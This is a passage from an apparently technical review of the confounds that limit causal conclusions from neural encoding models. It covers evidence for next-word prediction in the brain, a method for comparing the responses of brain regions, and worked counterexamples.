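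Randomly choosing which stimulus to show, and when, does not solve this problem. It removes any arrow into the stimulus S, but the graph still contains X₂ ← S → X₁ → Y. X₂ and the activity Y stay correlated because the stimulus is a common cause of both. Under rule S1, we can correctly conclude that the stimulus is a cause of Y, but not which of its properties is responsible. Testing on held-out stimuli does not help either if they come from the same pool and have the same correlation of 0.8.

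Stimuli from a different pool could expose the mistake. If the correlation in that pool were 0.2, the predictivity of the model based on X₂ would drop to 0.2, while a model based on X₁ would still predict perfectly. Weichwald and Peters recommend such tests across people, sessions and experiments. A model that contains all the causes should keep working as long as the new conditions don't change the mechanism. Some non-causal models also pass, so failing a test is more informative than passing it.

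The researcher could also add X₁ to the model, and the regression would then give X₁ a weight of 1 and X₂ a weight of 0. This works only if the researcher thinks of X₁ and measures it well. If the measurement of X₁ contains independent noise with a variance of 0.36, the weights become 0.5 for X₁ and 0.4 for X₂, so X₂ gets almost as much weight as X₁ even though only X₁ has an effect.

Even perfect measurements leave the choice of features ambiguous. We can replace X₁ and X₂ with their sum and their difference. Half the sum plus half the difference equals X₁, so this model also predicts Y perfectly, but it gives both features the same weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "feature fallacy" of treating a model's success as evidence for its particular features, since many other sets of features would have predicted equally well. Ridge regression reduces this ambiguity but doesn't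 remove it.

Photographs of natural scenes provide a real example. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, analysed fMRI recordings from four people who had each seen 1,386 photographs. Three areas of the brain respond strongly to scenes, and researchers disagree about which properties they respond to. The study compared three sets of features:

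- Fourier power, which measures how much coarse and fine detail an image has at each orientation
- the distance to the main content of the scene, as judged by human raters
- the categories of the objects in it

All three sets predicted activity in the scene areas, but they explained largely the same variance. Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any of the three hypotheses.

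As with the film clips, a simpler property probably explains the apparent effect of object labels. In the primary visual cortex, the model based on object categories gave positive weights to fruit and vegetables, prepared food and "creepy" animals. This area is known to respond to contrast, and the researchers think the weights probably reflect differences in Fourier power between the photographs. Specially designed stimuli can break such correlations, but drawing photographs at random from a collection preserves them.

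For some properties, it isn't clear what changing them alone would mean. Weichwald and Peters give the example of total cholesterol, which combines two types of lipoprotein with opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which type increases. "Meaning" in a story may be similar. A writer can make a passage more emotional by changing its words, events or characters, and a zone might respond differently to each.

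### Stories that nobody randomized

Studies with natural stories usually don't even randomize whole stimuli. The experimenter chooses a recording, and every participant hears the same sentences in the same order. Nakai (2026), in *Beyond the dichotomy between controlled and naturalistic paradigms*, observes that such studies often don't manipulate the features of a stimulus, so researchers introduce their hypotheses later, when they choose features for the model.

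This fixed order allows common causes related to time, such as the drift at the start of a scan that Antonello and colleagues found. Playing several stories in a random order would separate each story's content from the time since the session began, but not the end of a story from the tiredness or suspense that builds up as someone listens. The causal claim therefore still depends on the condition about outside factors, which Toneva and colleagues explicitly assume.

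The 2015 rules also assume independent samples, but readings taken every two seconds depend on those just before them. Ignoring this dependence can make a chance correlation look significant.

### Affected but not needed

Even if the stimulus affects a zone and the researcher has found the right property, the zone may be unnecessary for the task. In classical eyeblink conditioning, an animal hears a tone followed by a stimulus that makes it blink, and it learns to blink at the tone. The review *The little brain and the seahorse* reports that activity in the hippocampus reflects the tone, although animals can learn this task without a hippocampus.

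Whether animals need the hippocampus to learn to blink in response to a tone can depend on how loud the tone is. In *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2013) destroyed or temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus in guinea pigs. Neither procedure caused a significant deficit when the tone was loud, but the animals with lesions learned more slowly when it was soft. An encoding model could show that the hippocampus responds to both tones without revealing this difference in the effect of lesions.

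Silencing a zone can also mislead researchers, because the brain can compensate for the loss. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, trained four monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving or which of two flashes came first. The monkeys answered by looking left or right. The researchers then silenced the lateral intraparietal area, which is active during such decisions, on one side of the brain. At first the monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often, even when it was correct. In most sessions this bias had almost disappeared by the 500th trial, although the area was still silenced.

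Jeurissen and colleagues infer that other parts of the brain had compensated. If they had measured only the later trials, they would have found no effect and might have concluded that the area plays no part in the decision. The early trials show that it does play a part, although the monkeys could later manage without it.

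## Brain activity that seemed to anticipate the next word

According to an influential theory, the brain, like a language model, learns by predicting what comes next. Encoding models seem to offer a direct way to look for such predictions, by testing whether a word's features predict brain activity from just before the listener hears the word. If they do, the brain appears to already hold information about that word.

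### The podcast recordings

*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) reported this result in nine people with epilepsy. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast while a total of 1,339 electrodes, which doctors had implanted for medical reasons, recorded their brain activity. This method, called electrocorticography (ECoG), tracks the timing of neural activity to within tens of milliseconds, far more precisely than fMRI.

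The researchers represented each word by an embedding, a vector of 50 numbers. They used GloVe embeddings, which are derived from how often words occur near each other in large collections of text. A word has the same GloVe embedding wherever it appears. The embeddings inside a language model also depend on the preceding words, so it would not be surprising if they predicted activity from before the word started. For each electrode, the researchers fitted a separate regression at each of 161 time points, from two seconds before the word started to two seconds after.

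GloVe could predict the activity at 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere. Average predictivity at these electrodes peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began. Smoothing the signal could have made activity appear at most 93 milliseconds earlier, far too little to explain this.

Embeddings of predictable words also predicted brain activity before the word began better than embeddings of unpredictable words did. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the language model GPT-2 ranked it among the five most likely continuations. GPT-2 was a reasonable stand-in for a human listener. When other people guessed the podcast's words one by one, they got 28% right on average, and their success on each word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 assigned to it.

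The timing made these results look like strong evidence for prediction. A word can't affect the brain before anyone has said it, so Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the listener's brain was working out what would come next. But as with Granger causality, the order of events does not rule out a common cause. The speaker chose the earlier words and the next word as parts of the same sentence, and the earlier words affect the listener's brain:

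activity before the next word ← earlier words ← sentence → next word

In this graph the next word and the earlier activity are correlated even if the brain predicts nothing.

### How a word describes the one before it

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) developed this alternative explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. A listener who hears "Holmes" can guess that the previous word was "Sherlock". Neighbouring words may also share meaning, as in "green leaves", or grammar, as in "he goes", where both words mark the third person singular. A word's embedding therefore contains some information about the word before it, and a regression can use that information to predict the brain's response to the earlier word.

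Correlations between the embeddings of neighbouring words could produce both of the effects in the podcast study, even in a zone that doesn't predict the next word. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and a zone responds only to the word the listener has just heard. The zone's activity has a correlation of 0.5 with that word's embedding, and the rest is noise. If the embeddings of neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.3, the next word's embedding will predict the activity with a correlation of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the correlation between neighbours is instead 0.5 when the next word is predictable and 0.2 when it isn't, the next word's embedding will predict the activity with a correlation of 0.25 for predictable words and 0.10 for the others.

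### Running the analysis without a brain

Schönmann and colleagues tested whether real language has strong enough dependencies by looking for the same two effects in "passive control systems", which encode the stimulus but cannot predict upcoming words.

They first repeated the original analysis on magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories containing 85,719 words. Both effects appeared in all three people. Before the word began, predictivity was 17%, 25% and 46% higher for predictable words than for unpredictable ones. Even arbitrary embeddings, which are random numbers that identify a word but contain nothing about its meaning, predicted activity before the word began.

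The researchers then replaced the MEG reading at each moment with the embedding of the word being spoken. For example, when "methods" was the word of interest in "You know my methods, Watson", they replaced the earlier readings with the embeddings of "You", then "know", then "my". They used the regression to predict these embeddings from the embedding of "methods". Its predictions were better than chance with both GloVe and arbitrary embeddings, and GloVe did better when the next word was predictable.

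An encoding model of the brain has to translate between two kinds of data, embeddings and neural activity, so the other control paired embeddings with sound. The researchers described each word by its average energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. The next word's embedding predicted the sound of earlier words, and again the prediction was better when the next word was predictable. Speech may contain real hints of the next word, for example because speakers start shaping their mouths for it early. Such hints would not support the original inference, because activity in a brain that merely registered the sound would contain them too.

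Schönmann and colleagues found both effects in the words and sound of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. They also analysed MEG recordings from 27 people who had listened to about an hour of computer-generated speech. Here the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain activity and the sound, which they take as further support for their explanation. This evidence is weaker because each person heard less than a tenth as many words and the sound was measured more crudely, either of which could have hidden an effect.

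### Trying to remove the dependencies

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated this objection. If "Sherlock Holmes" occurs many times, a regression can learn to associate even an arbitrary embedding of "Holmes" with the brain's response to "Sherlock". They therefore removed repeated word pairs and found that arbitrary embeddings still predicted brain activity before the word.

Schönmann and colleagues applied this correction to their passive systems. Keeping only the first occurrence of each pair cut the Sherlock Holmes data to 43,670 words, but arbitrary embeddings could still predict the sound of earlier words. One likely reason is that different pairs can follow the same pattern. "Of the", "in the" and "on the" are different pairs, but a regression can learn from any two of them that "the" tends to follow a short preposition.

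A stricter correction, called residualisation, subtracts from each word's embedding whatever a linear regression can predict from the previous word's embedding. After this correction, a word's embedding no longer predicted the embeddings before it. But it still predicted the earlier sounds, and in natural speech it still predicted them better when the word was predictable.

For example, suppose three equally common words, A, B and C, have embeddings of −1, 0 and 1. A and C are long words and B is short. After A or C, the speaker always says a word with embedding 1, and after B a word with embedding 0. The best straight line for predicting the next embedding from the previous one is flat, so residualisation subtracts only a constant, and the next word still shows whether the previous word was long or short. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, but the problem remains as long as an embedding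 identifies its word, because a regression can then relearn what tends to come before that word.

Another of the original controls resembles Granger's test. Goldstein and colleagues predicted activity from an arbitrary embedding of the previous word, made of 50 random numbers, then added the embedding of the next word. This improved predictions of activity from before the next word began. However, 50 random numbers describe the previous word poorly in a linear model covering hundreds of different words. The podcast also averaged about one word every 0.35 seconds, so 0.8 seconds before a word began, the listener was typically hearing a word two or three back. The next word's embedding may therefore have improved predictions by supplying information about earlier words that the model lacked, as happened with the badly recorded hidden driver.

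### A test that a sound recording passes

A sound recording doesn't predict words, yet it passes this test. The result therefore can't show whether a brain is predicting words or only responding to what it has heard. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, calls this argument a reductio ad absurdum, because the original reasoning would imply that the recording was predicting too.

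Even if the argument is right, the brain may still make predictions. Schönmann and colleagues point out that reading times and the brain's responses after a word both depend on how predictable the word was. In the reviews the journal eLife published with their paper, one reviewer asked whether picking up on dependencies isn't just prediction. The researchers replied that a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in a sound, also contains the dependencies but does not generate predictions from them. Another reviewer asked whether any effect remained after accounting for the dependencies. The researchers answered that this method can't settle that, because changing the embeddings leaves the dependencies in the recordings.

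They suggest using the passive systems as a baseline. Activity before a word would then count as evidence of prediction only if embeddings predicted it better than they predict, say, the sound. Their MEG results did not meet this standard. But the comparison is hard to make fair, because MEG recordings are much noisier than measurements of sound, so the results could fall below the baseline even if the brain does predict.

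The same confound can arise with much simpler stimuli. An earlier MEG study by Demarchi and colleagues concluded that the brain activates a template of an expected tone before the tone sounds. *No evidence of neural feature-specific pre-activation* reanalysed the data and traced the result to the order of the tones. The most likely next tone was also physically similar to the previous one, so lingering activity from the previous tone looked like anticipation of the next.

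### Words that nobody said

Goldstein and colleagues also found evidence in GPT-2's wrong guesses. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2 might guess "ocean" when the next word is actually "rainforest". Embeddings of the wrong guesses predicted brain activity before the word began, while embeddings of the actual words predicted it afterwards. People's wrong guesses gave similar results. Since nobody had said "ocean", its apparent presence in the brain looks like a sign that the listener expected it.

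But GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess also carries information about those words. For this reason alone, a brain region that responds to "deep" might appear to represent "ocean". Schönmann and colleagues did not test wrong guesses on their passive systems, so it is unclear how much of this effect dependencies can explain.

*The Road Not Taken* (2025) extends the idea to several possible words. In recordings of spontaneous conversation, the average embedding of a language model's top candidates for the next word predicted brain activity before that word better than the embedding of any single candidate. The researchers conclude that the brain activates many alternatives in parallel. But the average may also summarize the preceding conversation better than any single candidate does, so this result needs the same comparison with a passive system.

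### Comparing activity before and after the word

If the brain activates its representation of a word early, the activity before the word should resemble the activity after it. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, using the Sherlock Holmes MEG data and, in a later version, also the podcast ECoG data. They confirmed that a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word, even after they removed what it shared with the embeddings of the eight preceding words.

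The researchers then fitted a model at one time point and tested it at another. A model fitted about 300 milliseconds after the start of a word, when predictivity was highest, could predict earlier activity only in a narrow window just before the word. It could no longer do this once the researchers removed the correlation between activity before and after the word. Yet a model fitted directly to the earlier activity still predicted that activity, so most of what it captured was not an early version of the response to the word.

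They also added the next word's embedding to a model that already had the current word's. Predictions did not improve until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when the listener was usually already hearing the next one. This seems to conflict with the improvement Goldstein and colleagues found when they added the next word to the previous one. But their model used arbitrary embeddings, which may have left more for the next word to explain.

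The eLife reviewers of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* had several reservations:

- A prediction may use a different neural code from the response to the word itself, for instance a more abstract one. The lack of overlap would then rule out only an early copy of that response.
- A regression might relearn dependencies after the researchers have removed correlations from the data, as Schönmann and colleagues had warned.
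- The paper gave too little information about the reliability of its results, such as significance tests and noise levels.

In a provisional response, Azizpour and colleagues accepted the point about neural codes. They argued that their other analysis still counts against abstract predictions, because adding the next word should have helped if the brain represented it in any form that a linear model can read. That argument relies on finding no improvement, so it depends heavily on the statistical tests they promised to add. They also agreed that leftover dependencies might explain why embeddings still predict activity before the word.

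### Speakers and listeners

The team behind the podcast study does not appear to have replied directly to these criticisms, but it has kept its interpretation. Goldstein, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations*, recorded about 100 hours of everyday conversation from four patients with implanted electrodes. While the patients listened, the embeddings of probable words again predicted the brain activity before those words better than the embeddings of improbable words did. The researchers attribute this to prediction, although the passive systems show the same pattern.

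While the patients spoke, the pattern reversed. Of 123 electrodes, 110 showed higher predictivity before improbable words and only 4 before probable ones. This is harder to explain by dependencies alone, which should favour probable words whoever is speaking. A speaker's brain would also plausibly contain information about a word the speaker is preparing to say. However, speakers paused 100 to 150 milliseconds longer before improbable words, so the recordings from just before those words contained less of the previous word and more silence. Comparing probable and improbable words that followed pauses of equal length would show whether the reversal depends on pause length.

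## A test of whether two brain regions respond in the same way

Toneva and colleagues fit an encoding model to one brain zone and test how well it predicts another. They combine this with a second measure, which needs no features, to sort pairs of zones into four groups, based on whether the stimulus affects both zones in the same way and whether the researcher's features capture the reason. Azizpour and colleagues later fitted a model at one moment and tested it at another to see whether the brain responds in the same way before and after a word.

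### The effect of the stimulus on each zone

The test checks whether a stimulus S has the same effect on two zones, which section one called the same response. This means that P(Y₁ | do(S)) and P(Y₂ | do(S)) match. Without confounding, these equal the ordinary conditional distributions P(Y₁ | S) and P(Y₂ | S).

Connections between the zones might seem to spoil this. Suppose the stimulus affects zone 2, which drives zone 1, so the graph is S → Y₂ → Y₁. To find the effect on zone 1 of setting the stimulus to s, we average over the values that zone 2 might take:

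P(y₁ | do(S = s)) = ∫ P(y₁ | y₂) P(y₂ | s) dy₂ = P(y₁ | s)

The first term in the integral describes how zone 1 depends on zone 2, and the second describes how zone 2 depends on the stimulus. Setting the stimulus changes neither term, so both can be estimated from an ordinary recording. If the stimulus also affects zone 1 directly, the first term becomes P(y₁ | y₂, s) and the same conclusion holds. Toneva and colleagues work through the possible arrangements of two zones and then three.

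This gives the total effect over all paths. Suppose one unit of loudness raises activity in zone 2 by 2 units and also raises zone 1 directly by 1, and each unit of activity in zone 2 raises zone 1 by 0.5. The total effect on zone 1 is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, the same as on zone 2. The zones respond to loudness in the same way, but silencing zone 2 would halve the response of zone 1, while silencing zone 1 would leave zone 2 unchanged. So even a perfect test of whether two zones respond in the same way would not show whether they have the same role.

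### Shared and individual responses

Good predictivity in both zones does not settle the question, because the regression finds separate weights for each zone. Toneva and colleagues make this explicit by writing the activity of zone 1 as a sum of six terms:

Y₁ = g₁(X) + h₁(Z) + ε₁ + g₁₂(X) + h₁₂(Z) + ε₁₂

X is the stimulus representation, and Z stands for the stimulus properties that it misses. The functions g and h are responses to X and Z, and ε is noise. The first three terms belong to zone 1 alone, and zone 2 shares the last three. An encoding model of zone 1 captures g₁(X) and g₁₂(X) together, so its predictivity does not show how much each contributes.

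For example, suppose half the variance in each zone is a response to X and the other half is noise that the zones do not share. An ideal model would have a predictivity of √0.5, or about 0.71, in both zones, whether the zones had the same response to X or two unrelated responses.

Zone generalization distinguishes these cases. If Ŷ₁ is the prediction for held-out stimuli from the model fitted to zone 1, then

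zone generalization(1, 2) = corr(Ŷ₁, Y₂)

In the example, it is 0.71 if the response is common to both zones and 0 if the responses are unrelated.

This measure covers only the properties in X. Zone residuals are meant to cover the rest. For each participant P, the researcher predicts zone 1 from zone 2 with a simple regression and keeps what is left over:

R_P = Y₁,P − β_P Y₂,P

The next step is to correlate these leftovers between every two participants and take the average. With M participants,

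zone residuals(1, 2) = 1/(M² − M) × Σ corr(R_P, R_Q), summed over all P ≠ Q

The reasoning comes from an older measure, inter-subject correlation, the same average computed on a zone's whole activity instead of the leftovers. People who watch a film in separate scanning sessions have only the film in common, so activity that recurs from person to person must be a response to it. If the leftovers also recur, the film affects zone 1 in a way that zone 2's activity does not account for. The test can detect this effect even if no feature in the model describes it.

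Artefacts that occur in everyone at the same time, such as drift at the start of a scan, would break this reasoning.

Noise lowers both measures, so Toneva and colleagues divide them by a noise ceiling, the square root of the inter-subject correlation. In a zone with an inter-subject correlation of 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, and a zone generalization of 0.3 becomes 0.6. For zone generalization, they use the ceiling of the zone being predicted, because in their simulations noise in that zone affected the measure much more than noise in the zone that supplied the model.

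### The four conclusions

The method applies only when the encoding model significantly predicts both zones in a pair. The two measures then lead to one of four conclusions.

| Conclusion | Zone generalization | Zone residuals | The stimulus affects the zones | The stimulus-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | High | Mostly differently | Captures some of the properties responsible |
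| B | Low | Low | Partly alike, partly differently | Misses properties that affect the zones alike |
| C | High | Low | Mostly alike | Captures some of the properties responsible |
| D | High | High | Partly alike, partly differently | Misses properties that affect the zones differently |

In B, the least intuitive case, the model of one zone does not predict activity in the other, yet little recurring activity remains in zone 1 after we subtract what zone 2 predicts. The zones must therefore share something that the features do not describe.

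B and D are also meant to help researchers improve their features. If a pair of zones falls under D and new features raise predictivity in one zone while the other two measures stay about the same, those features probably describe something specific to that zone.

### Simulations and cut-offs

To find out what counts as "high" and "low", Toneva and colleagues simulated two participants with two zones each. X and Z each consisted of four groups of features: one affected only zone 1, one only zone 2, one both zones and one neither. The setting α controlled how much of the zones' responses to X came from the group that affected both zones rather than the separate groups, and δ controlled how much of the remaining activity came from Z rather than noise. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

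As α increased, zone generalization rose while predictivity and zone residuals hardly changed. As δ increased, only zone residuals rose. The cut-offs for the brain data were the midpoints between the extremes, about 0.4 for zone generalization and 0.6 for zone residuals.

The researchers also simulated zones that drive each other. In one version, the stimulus reached zone 2 only through zone 1. Zone residuals correctly stayed low at every value of δ, because every property that affected one zone also affected the other. Zone generalization was still informative, except when the features explained little of the activity in either zone, so a low value in a poorly predicted region means very little.

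The cut-offs are hard to apply to a real brain. In the main simulations, the represented properties and everything else contributed equally to each zone's activity, which may not be true of real regions. Toneva and colleagues suggest replacing the cut-offs with permutation tests, which shuffle the data to estimate what values arise by chance. That would be less arbitrary, but a value can be well above chance and still be small.

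The evidence is also stronger for separating C from D than for separating A from B. The reported rise in zone residuals occurs at high values of α, where the zones share their response to X. This supports separating C from D. Separating A from B would require zone residuals to behave in the same way when the zones do not share that response.

### Two sets of film recordings

Toneva and colleagues applied the method to two fMRI datasets. In the first, from the Human Connectome Project, 90 people watched about an hour of short film clips. In the second, from a Canadian project called Courtois NeuroMod, six people watched all of the film *Hidden Figures*, which took about two hours. The researchers averaged the voxels within each of 268 regions of a standard brain atlas and selected the 55 regions that overlapped with known language areas.

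The features were vectors from ELMo, a language model that the researchers gave transcripts of the films' speech, 25 words at a time. A ridge regression predicted each region's activity from these vectors, and its predictions were significant in 34 language regions in both datasets.

Zone generalization varied widely among them, and for some pairs it was negative. The researchers give one example of each conclusion:

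- A: the left posterior temporal cortex and the left angular gyrus, which respond mostly differently.
- B: the left inferior frontal gyrus and its orbital part, which share a response to something the features miss.
- C: the left and right posterior temporal cortex, which respond mostly alike.
- D: the anterior and posterior parts of the left temporal cortex, which share one response but also differ in a way the features miss.

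These four results were the same in both datasets. The patterns also looked similar in individual participants, although those shown from the larger dataset were the six whose language regions the model predicted best. The datasets came from laboratories in different countries, with different films and scanner settings, so a peculiarity of one recording can't explain the agreement.

To see how many participants the method needs, the researchers drew random samples of 2 to 89 people from the larger dataset, with 100 samples for each size. Zone residuals were unstable with fewer than five people and stabilized with five to ten. The six people in the Courtois data are therefore close to the minimum.

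Before fitting the regression, the researchers reduced ELMo's vectors to their ten main components, which kept only about half of the variance, so a property that seems to be missing from ELMo could be in the half they discarded. The films also had pictures, faces and music, while the features described only the words. The D result, which Toneva and colleagues read as a sign of missing language properties, might therefore come from differences in how the anterior and posterior temporal cortex respond to voices or faces.

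### Two properties that occur together

A more basic problem arises when properties of the stimulus are correlated. The example below is not in the paper, but its numbers follow from the paper's formulas.

Zone 1 responds only to a property X₁, say the loudness of a film's soundtrack. Zone 2 responds only to X₂, how frightening the scene is. Both properties have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation across the film is 0.8. There is no noise, every participant responds in the same way, and the representation contains both properties. The measures come out as follows:

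- Predictivity is 1 in both zones, since the regression finds that Ŷ₁ = X₁ and Ŷ₂ = X₂.
- Zone generalization is the correlation between X₁ and X₂, which is 0.8 in both directions.
- Predicting zone 1 from zone 2 leaves X₁ − 0.8X₂. This has a variance of only 0.36, but it is identical in every participant, so zone residuals are 1.

The inter-subject correlation is also 1, so normalizing changes nothing. Both measures are above their cut-offs, and the method returns D. According to D, some property affects both zones alike, and the representation misses a property that affects them differently. Both statements are false, because loudness affects only zone 1, fear affects only zone 2, and the representation contains both. A researcher who trusted the result would look for a missing feature that does not exist.

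One could defend the first statement, but not the second, by pointing to a common cause of the two properties, such as the director's decision to make a scene dramatic. Changing that decision would change the responses of both zones, but through different properties, and a loud, cheerful scene would still activate one zone without the other.

As with a single zone, testing on held-out parts of the same film does not reveal the error. In another film, where the correlation is 0.2, zone generalization for the same zones would also be 0.2, and the method would correctly return A. If the correlation is high in both films, the method will return D for both datasets, so agreement between datasets does not rule out this error.

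The simulations could not have revealed the problem because they drew each group of features independently. The properties that affected only zone 1 were therefore uncorrelated with those that affected only zone 2, and a model of one zone could predict the other only if both responded to the common group. High zone generalization does indicate a shared property in that case, but not necessarily with natural films and stories, where the properties that affect each zone are correlated.

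The researcher could catch part of the error by also fitting an encoding model to the leftovers, X₁ − 0.8X₂. Here the features would predict the leftovers perfectly, with weights of 1 and −0.8, which shows that nothing is missing from the features. In a true case of D like the one in the simulations, where half of each zone's variance is a shared response to X and the other half is a separate response to Z, the features would predict the leftovers with a correlation of only about 0.41.

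To find out that the zones follow different properties, the researcher has to separate those properties. Schultheiss (2025) describes two ways to do this, variance partitioning and the residual approach. The residual approach is the kind of subtraction that Schönmann and colleagues applied to neighbouring words. In the example, the part of loudness that fear does not predict has a correlation of 0.6 with zone 1 and 0 with zone 2, which makes the difference between the zones obvious. But the researcher has to know which two properties to separate, and the entries of a language model's vector have no labels such as "loudness" and "fear".

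### Opposite responses and noisy recordings

The method also has trouble with the retinal cells that Toneva and colleagues use to introduce it. Suppose an on-centre cell's activity is the brightness b plus noise, and an off-centre cell's activity is −b plus noise. Brightness is the only feature and has a variance of 1, and the noise in each cell has a variance of 0.25.

Predictivity is 0.89 in both cells and zone generalization is −0.89, well below the cut-off. To compute the residuals, we predict the first cell's response from the second's. The regression gives the second cell a negative weight, −0.8, and so removes most of the response to light. The residuals correlate at only 0.09 across participants. Because both measures are low, the method returns B, which implies that the cells share a response to some property the features miss. But brightness is the only property involved, the model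 includes it, and it affects the cells in opposite ways.

This happens because the regression treats an opposite response as if it were the same response. Toneva and colleagues advise using zone residuals to interpret negative values of zone generalization, but here the residuals create the error. It would be better to treat a strongly negative value as a separate result that indicates an opposite response, not just as a low value.

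Noise can also change the conclusion. Zone residuals are a correlation, so they measure how reliably the leftovers recur, not how large they are. Suppose both zones respond to the same property with a variance of 1, and zone 1 also has a tiny response of its own with a variance of 0.01. Without noise, the tiny response recurs perfectly, so zone residuals are 1 and the method returns D. Adding noise with a variance of 0.09 to zone 1 lowers zone residuals to 0.1 and changes the conclusion to C, even though the zones' responses to the film are the same as before.

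Noise in the other zone has the opposite effect and can make most of a shared response look unshared. If two zones respond identically but each recording has nine times as much noise as signal, the regression can't remove much of the shared response. The leftovers then have an inter-subject correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the whole activity.

Because the test uses correlations, it also can't detect differences in scale. A zone that responds twice as strongly as another, but with the same ups and downs, correlates perfectly with it. Responding "in the same way" here means rising and falling together, which is weaker than having equal distributions P(Y₁ | do(S)) and P(Y₂ | do(S)).

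### Comparing the zones directly, or by their weights

The most common way to relate two brain regions is functional connectivity, the correlation between their recordings in the same person. In *Model connectivity*, Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues point out that breathing, heartbeat and head movement can make these recordings correlate even when the regions share no information. Functional connectivity also does not identify which features of a stimulus produce the correlation.

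In the simulations by Toneva and colleagues, functional connectivity stayed flat as the zones shared more of their response to X. This is partly because the design replaced one kind of shared activity with another and kept the total constant. The result is still a fair illustration, because a correlation between two recordings does not depend on where the shared activity comes from.

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between responses instead of the responses themselves. For each pair of stimuli, the researcher measures how different a zone's two responses are, then checks whether the pairs that differ most in one zone also differ most in another. This measure was also flat in the simulations. It would also not detect the difference between the retinal cells. If a bright and a dim spot produce responses of 3 and 1 in the on-centre cell and −3 and −1 in the off-centre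 cell, the distance is 2 in both cells.

A third option is to compare the weights of the two encoding models. Meschke and colleagues used brain recordings from nine people listening to stories to group 20,484 points on the cortex by the similarity of their weights. This produced 12 networks, and they compared them with 14 derived from functional connectivity. They used the average weights in each network to predict the activity of individual participants. The networks based on weights gave correlations about 0.08 higher on average. The comparison somewhat favours these networks, because averaging weights works best in groups whose weights are already similar.

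Comparing weights works better than zone generalization in the example with loudness and fear. The model of zone 1 has weights of 1 and 0, and that of zone 2 has weights of 0 and 1, so they clearly differ. Toneva and colleagues prefer zone generalization because it ignores differences in weights that do not affect predictions. But the researcher may want to know about these differences, since they affect predictions once the two properties stop occurring together.

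Ridge regression weakens this advantage because it spreads weight over correlated features. If the penalty λ equals the number of readings, the weights for zone 1 become about 0.40 for loudness and 0.24 for fear, and those for zone 2 are the reverse. Predictivity falls only from 1 to 0.97, but the two sets of weights now have a cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Zone generalization also rises, from 0.80 to 0.92. Researchers need a strong penalty when they have many features and noisy data, as they usually do in fMRI.

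### Later uses

Later studies have adopted zone generalization more readily than the full method with its four conclusions. In *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity from five pairs of epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes while they talked to each other. They used GPT-2's vectors for each word to fit a model to the speaker's activity, then tested the model on the listener's. It worked best when fitted to the speaker's activity about 425 milliseconds before a word began and tested on the listener's activity about 125 milliseconds after it began. Random vectors gave results near zero, and vectors from an untrained GPT-2 did much worse than those from the trained one, so the result depends on the structure of language GPT-2 learned.

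The researchers also tested models across regions within one person, and they describe this as a test of whether two regions "use the same linguistic features". The loudness example shows why this description goes too far. Regions that respond to different but correlated features would also pass, and "use" is a claim about what later processes do with the activity, which the test does not measure.

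Samara, Zada and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical language areas are coupled via a soft hierarchy*, analysed fMRI recordings of 46 people who heard two 13-minute stories. They took features from three stages of Whisper, a speech recognition network: close to the sound, after the network had processed the speech, and at the level of words in context. They fitted a model to a zone in one person and compared its predictions with the average activity of another zone in everyone else. This removes noise that the two zones share within one brain. It also tests whether each model works for a new story and for new people.

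Features close to the sound best linked the early auditory cortex to the neighbouring part of the temporal lobe. Further along the temporal lobe, the features of words in context did best. As a ceiling, the researchers used the correlation between one person's activity in the first zone and other people's average activity in the second, which includes any shared response to the story, whatever its cause. The features always fell short of this ceiling, so the zones share something that Whisper's features do not capture. This is a more direct sign of a missing shared property than conclusion B, because it does not depend on subtracting one noisy recording from another.

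The result for the early auditory cortex and the inferior frontal cortex is hard to interpret. The two had a positive correlation across people, but all three sets of features gave negative values for this pair. Samara and colleagues suggest that differences in timing may partly explain this. A model fitted to one zone includes that zone's delay, so two zones with the same response at different times can seem to respond differently.

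They conclude that language regions are coupled through "feature-specific communication channels", but their measure does not show that the regions communicate. Two unconnected regions that receive the story along separate paths would give the same result, because the story is a common cause of the activity in both.

A newer approach fits one model to two sets of data at once. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned 30 pairs of people during conversations and compared speaking with listening at the same place in the brain. They used one model that had to apply the same weights to both activities and another that could apply different weights. They attribute 80% of the predictivity in their 11 language-related regions to shared weights. This percentage was lowest in the early auditory cortex and in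 areas that control the mouth and tongue, as one would expect if hearing and articulation need their own features.

Requiring equal weights is stricter than zone generalization, but two zones that respond to different features can still meet the requirement if those features are correlated. In the loudness example, the best single set of weights for the two zones is 0.5 for loudness and 0.5 for fear. That model predicts each zone with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 1 for separate models, even though the zones respond to no common property.

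## Network features that predict the brain and the claim of shared computation

Zone generalization compares two parts of the brain. Researchers also use encoding models to compare a part of the brain with a layer of an artificial network. When the layer's activations predict the brain recording well, some conclude that the network and the brain perform similar computations.

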